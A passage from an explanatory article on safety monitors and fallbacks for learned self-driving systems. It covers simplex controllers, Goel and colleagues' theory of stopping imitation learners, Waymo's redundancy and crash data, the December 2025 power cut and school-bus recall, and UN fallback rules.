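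Sha illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose a programmer can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. The programmer can run the fast program first and pass its output to the slow one, which finishes quickly if the list is already in order and sorts it if not. This works as long as the fast program doesn't lose or alter any items. Sha's aviation example is the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

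The decision logic needs to know from which states the simple controller can still recover. For a linear system, engineers can describe a set of such states by

$$V(x) = x^\top P x \le 1$$

Here $x$ is the system's deviation from its target state. Engineers choose the matrix $P$ so that $V$ always falls when the simple controller is running, and so that every state with $V \le 1$ is within the safety limits. The complex controller may take any action that keeps $V \le 1$ in the next state.

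For a car approaching a stopped lorry, the simple controller could just brake. The complex policy may keep driving while the distance $d$ to the lorry satisfies

$$d \ge v\,(t_c + t_b) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

This is the usual stopping distance, except that the time between checks, $t_c$, plus the delay before the brakes act, $t_b$, replaces the driver's reaction time. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with checks every 0.1 seconds, a brake delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the limit is about 41 m. If the logic triggers braking only when the lorry is 35 m away, the car hits it at about 26 km/h, even though the braking controller works perfectly. A limit of 60 m would be safer, but would also interrupt a policy that was about to brake normally from 55 m.

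The formula requires a correct value for $d$. Aircraft sensors measure quantities such as airspeed fairly directly, but a car has to infer a lorry's position from images and echoes. If perception misses the lorry, the decision logic will not respond to it.

NVIDIA's classical stack serves as the simple controller, but it is complex. Huang said it took six or seven years to build. Its developers can test its parts against ISO 26262, but those tests don't prove that perception will detect every pedestrian. NVIDIA's safety report treats perception failures as a separate problem and requires only that they be sufficiently rare.

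### Checking the path and recognising the unfamiliar

A rule check tests the planned trajectory by placing the car's outline at each future point and looking for overlaps with the predicted positions of other road users. It can also check whether the car stays within the road edges and speed limits and could still stop. This would catch TFv5's plan to drive into a vehicle it had detected, even if the network gave that plan high confidence.

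The check depends on the object list and the predictions. If a cyclist turns unexpectedly, a path that passed the check may become dangerous a second later. Rules against collision also don't cover a car that stands still for no reason, so a policy with the inertia problem would not violate them by staying frozen at a green light indefinitely.

Another method checks the inputs instead of the plan. Pomerleau's network compared the camera image with its own reconstruction and treated a poor match as a warning. Later systems can compare a network's internal features with those it produced in training. Engineers use familiar drives to set the threshold for a warning, for example at a level of mismatch that only one familiar frame in a thousand exceeds.

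Unfamiliar scenes are often harmless. A bus with a strange advertisement may look very different from the training data but need no special response. A policy can also fail in a familiar scene, for example by misjudging a gap at an ordinary junction. NVIDIA's safety report describes research in which a model predicts how a scene will develop to identify which anomalies could affect safety. The car would then respond only to those.

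In an interview with S&P Global, Ali Kani, who leads NVIDIA's automotive business, said the company's driving software contains tens of thousands of monitors and compared them to the error checks in computer memory. The comparison suggests many of the monitors look for corrupted results. Such checks are useful, but they don't detect poor decisions by an uncorrupted network.

### A theory of imitation learners that stop

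A third approach trains several policies on the same demonstrations and stops the car when they disagree. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) analyse this approach mathematically in *Learning When to Stop* for a change in dynamics, such as the loss of grip on an icy road.

From the training environment, the learner receives both the situations the expert encountered and the actions the expert took, but from the new environment it receives only the situations. For example, dashcam videos from another city would show the road but not the steering commands.

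The method has four steps:

1. Find the policies that match the expert's action in every training situation, and pick one of them to drive.
2. Use the recordings from the new environment to choose a small group of the other matching policies as validators.
3. Let the chosen policy drive while every validator would take the same action.
4. Stop, or hand over to the expert, at the first disagreement.

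For example, two policies may steer identically on every dry curve in the training data but differently on an icy one. The policies' disagreement shows that the data don't determine how to steer there.

Using every matching policy as a validator would make the car stop far too often, because some policy would disagree almost anywhere. Goel and colleagues prove that a few are enough. If someone draws 19 validators and one rival from the same pool, the rival is equally likely to be any of the 20, so the chance that it disagrees with the driving policy earlier than all the validators is at most 5%. A result from game theory extends this to every possible rival, including the unknown expert. On average, $\lceil 1/\rho \rceil$ validators then stop too late on at most a fraction $\rho$ of the recorded drives. The number of validators needed doesn't depend on how long the drives are.

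The guarantee covers two quantities: how often the policy stops in the training environment, and how much extra cost it incurs in the new one before stopping. With $n$ drives from each environment, and for $n$ large enough, both are at most

$$6\sqrt{\frac{6k\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $k$ is $\log_2(5/\delta)$, rounded up. The cost is a fraction of the highest possible cost of a drive. As in Foster's analysis of cloning, the length of the drive does not appear.

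For a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, $k$ is 7, and limiting both quantities to 5% takes about 8.4 million drives from each environment. Driving networks have far more than a million possible settings. The formula describes the worst case, so it shows that such a guarantee is possible, but not how much data a particular car needs.

If policies act partly at random, a single disagreement means little. Goel and colleagues instead add up the differences between the action probabilities $p$ and $q$ of two policies, using the squared Hellinger distance:

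$$d_H^2(p,q) = 1 - \sum_a \sqrt{p(a)\,q(a)}$$

If one policy goes left or right with equal probability and another goes left 60% of the time, the distance between them is about 0.005 per decision. With a total allowance of 0.1, the car would stop at the 20th such decision. A larger allowance means fewer needless stops, but lets the policy drift farther from what the expert would do.

### What stopping early achieved in experiments

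Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version in five simulated environments, with only 30 demonstrations for each. They set the allowance so that the policy stopped in at most 5% of 100 trial episodes in the training environment. An expert took over after each stop. In the table, 100% in the third column would mean that the policy and expert together did as well as the expert alone, and 0% that stopping brought no improvement:

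| Environment | Change | Gap to the expert closed | Stops in the training environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | Motors at 40% of normal torque | 51% | 1.6% |

Handing over control at random in half of all episodes would close about half the gap, but it would also stop half the episodes in the familiar environment. The validators closed at least as much of the gap with far fewer needless stops.

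Choosing the validators carefully clearly helped only for the pendulum. At a 5% stopping rate, the chosen validators closed 99.8% of the gap, compared with 73% for a random group of the same size. In the other environments, random groups and a simple vote did about as well. Whether the policies could disagree at all mattered more. For the walker, near-copies of the driving policy closed 16% of the gap, while validators that had learned to disagree with it on the new recordings closed 51%.

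The method worked poorly when dangerous situations looked familiar. With wind or a milder loss of torque, it closed only 11–14% of the walker's gap. After a single shove at the start, it closed none of it, because the later situations resembled the training data. In one version of Space Invaders, handing over to the expert late was worse than letting the policy continue, because the expert could no longer recover.

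The theory is hard to apply on the road for three reasons. It needs recordings of an expert in the new conditions, which may not exist before the first ice storm or power cut. Its limit on how often the policy stops applies only in the training environment, so a large change can make the policy stop on nearly every drive. It also assumes that an expert can take over at any moment at no cost. Goel and colleagues acknowledge all three limitations. A robotaxi company has to pay for each stop, and its experts may all be busy at once.

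### Waymo's backup systems

Waymo's sixth-generation system, presented in 2024, has 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars with overlapping fields of view. If dirt covers one camera, neighbouring cameras still cover part of the same area, and lidar and radar still measure the distance to objects there. The car also has microphones to pick up sirens.

Waymo's safety report describes backups for the rest of the car. A second computer runs all the time and can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. The car also has a second braking system and a second steering motor with its own controller and power supply. Separate collision-avoidance software monitors the road immediately ahead and behind. In a December 2025 account of its software, Waymo also described an onboard layer that checks the trajectories from its learned model, much as NVIDIA's classical stack does.

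The brakes and steering are the easiest of these to verify. A steering motor either turns the wheels by the commanded angle or it doesn't, and a second motor can do the same job. There is no test this simple for whether a path is sensible.

### What the crash rates measure

In 2025, Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano published a study in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* comparing crash rates for Waymo's driverless cars with a human benchmark. It covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the benchmark, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. In Waymo's later figures, which cover 127 million miles up to September 2025, the reduction in serious-injury crashes was 91%.

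The researchers compared Waymo's vehicles with human-driven passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas, adjusting for where Waymo drives. This avoids the worst flaw in Tesla's figures, which compare different kinds of road. The researchers also adjusted the human figures for minor injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

The human group still includes drunk and exhausted drivers and many old cars without automatic braking, while Waymo's cars are all fairly new and well maintained. Waymo can also suspend its service in bad conditions when other people still have to drive. Waymo's own employees did the analysis, though they published their methods. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. At the average US rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, we would expect one or two deaths in 127 million miles.

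These confounders would have to be very large to explain a reduction of 85 or 90%, so the result is good evidence that the whole system crashes less often than people do on those streets. It can't show how much of the benefit comes from lidar, the backup computer, the learned model or cautious driving, because Waymo doesn't run a comparable fleet without them. Crash rates also leave out failures that don't end in a crash, such as the two that led Waymo to suspend its San Francisco service and to recall its software in December 2025.

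### Dark traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions, some long enough to block traffic, and the company suspended its service.

The Waymo cars' sensors were working during the power cut. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm its assessment of the situation. The power cut produced so many requests at once that answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

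Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 800 cars each reach a dark junction every two minutes, and one in ten arrivals leads to a request for help, or 40 requests a minute. Ten workers, who might have almost nothing to do on an ordinary day, can answer only 20 a minute if each request takes 30 seconds. After five minutes, about 90 cars are waiting.

Each car could fall back on remote help, but all the cars shared it, so the power cut was a common cause of failure across the fleet. Adding another lidar to each car would not have helped. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, which reduces requests for remote help but also removes some human checks.

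### Stopped school buses

US drivers generally must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because the vehicles could drive past such buses. Austin's school district had reported 19 cases since the start of the school year, some of them after Waymo had begun to change the software. In an earlier case in Atlanta, a car stopped beside the bus and then drove around it.

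The Atlanta car had evidently detected something to stop for, and its mistake was to drive on past the school bus. A rule check could have corrected this, but only if it included the school-bus rule and recognised the lights and the stop arm. An ordinary collision check would allow the path around the bus as long as no child was in view, and a second measurement of the distance to the bus could not have corrected the mistake either.

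Waymo's cars were too hesitant at the dark junctions and too willing to go at the buses, so making the whole system more cautious would have helped with the buses but lengthened the queues at the junctions. Waymo needed the system to judge each situation better, which no single threshold can achieve.

### When stopping is the hazard

Suppose the car's software estimates a probability $p$ that driving on will lead to a serious failure. If a stop would prevent it, stopping is the better choice when

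$$p > \frac{c_{\text{stop}}}{c_{\text{fail}}}$$

where $c_{\text{stop}}$ and $c_{\text{fail}}$ are the expected harms of the stop and the failure. Let the failure count as 10,000. If a stop on a quiet street counts as 1, the car should stop whenever $p$ exceeds 0.01%. In a fast motorway lane, where another vehicle may hit the car from behind, the stop might count as 100 and the threshold rises to 1%. A stationary car can also block an ambulance, and hundreds of them can block a district.

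Pulling over takes the car out of traffic but requires more driving after something has gone wrong. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the robotaxi then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a side impact, and dragged the pedestrian about 6 m.

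In NVIDIA's documents, the fallback depends on the level of automation. At Level 2, where the driver supervises throughout, the system returns control to the driver. At Level 4, where the car drives without a driver within defined conditions, it must keep operating after a fault until it reaches a safe state. Wu told The Verge that a Level 4 car must survive any single failure, for example by using its local perception to pull over after it loses GPS. For Level 4 cars, NVIDIA's *Physical AI Takes the Wheel* specifies two main computer chips, 14 cameras, nine radars and three lidars.

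### What UN rules require of a fallback

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, already sets out a fallback for when the system reaches its limits. The system first signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the signal, though the manoeuvre may begin at once after a severe failure. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, usually at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

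At 108 km/h, a car travels 300 m in those ten seconds and needs another 113 m to stop. Its sensors, computer, steering and brakes therefore have to work for more than 400 m after the system detects that it can't continue normally. If fog blocks the only sensors that can detect the lane, the car can't carry out the manoeuvre reliably, even with good brakes.

A broader UN regulation, whose text a UN working party approved in January 2026, covers automated driving systems in general, including those in cars with no driver. If nobody is available to take over, the system must bring the car to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The manufacturer must also support its claims with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and report on safety after the cars are in use. This reporting matters for failures like the one in San Francisco, where each car had reached a stable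 stop but the number stopped at once created the danger.
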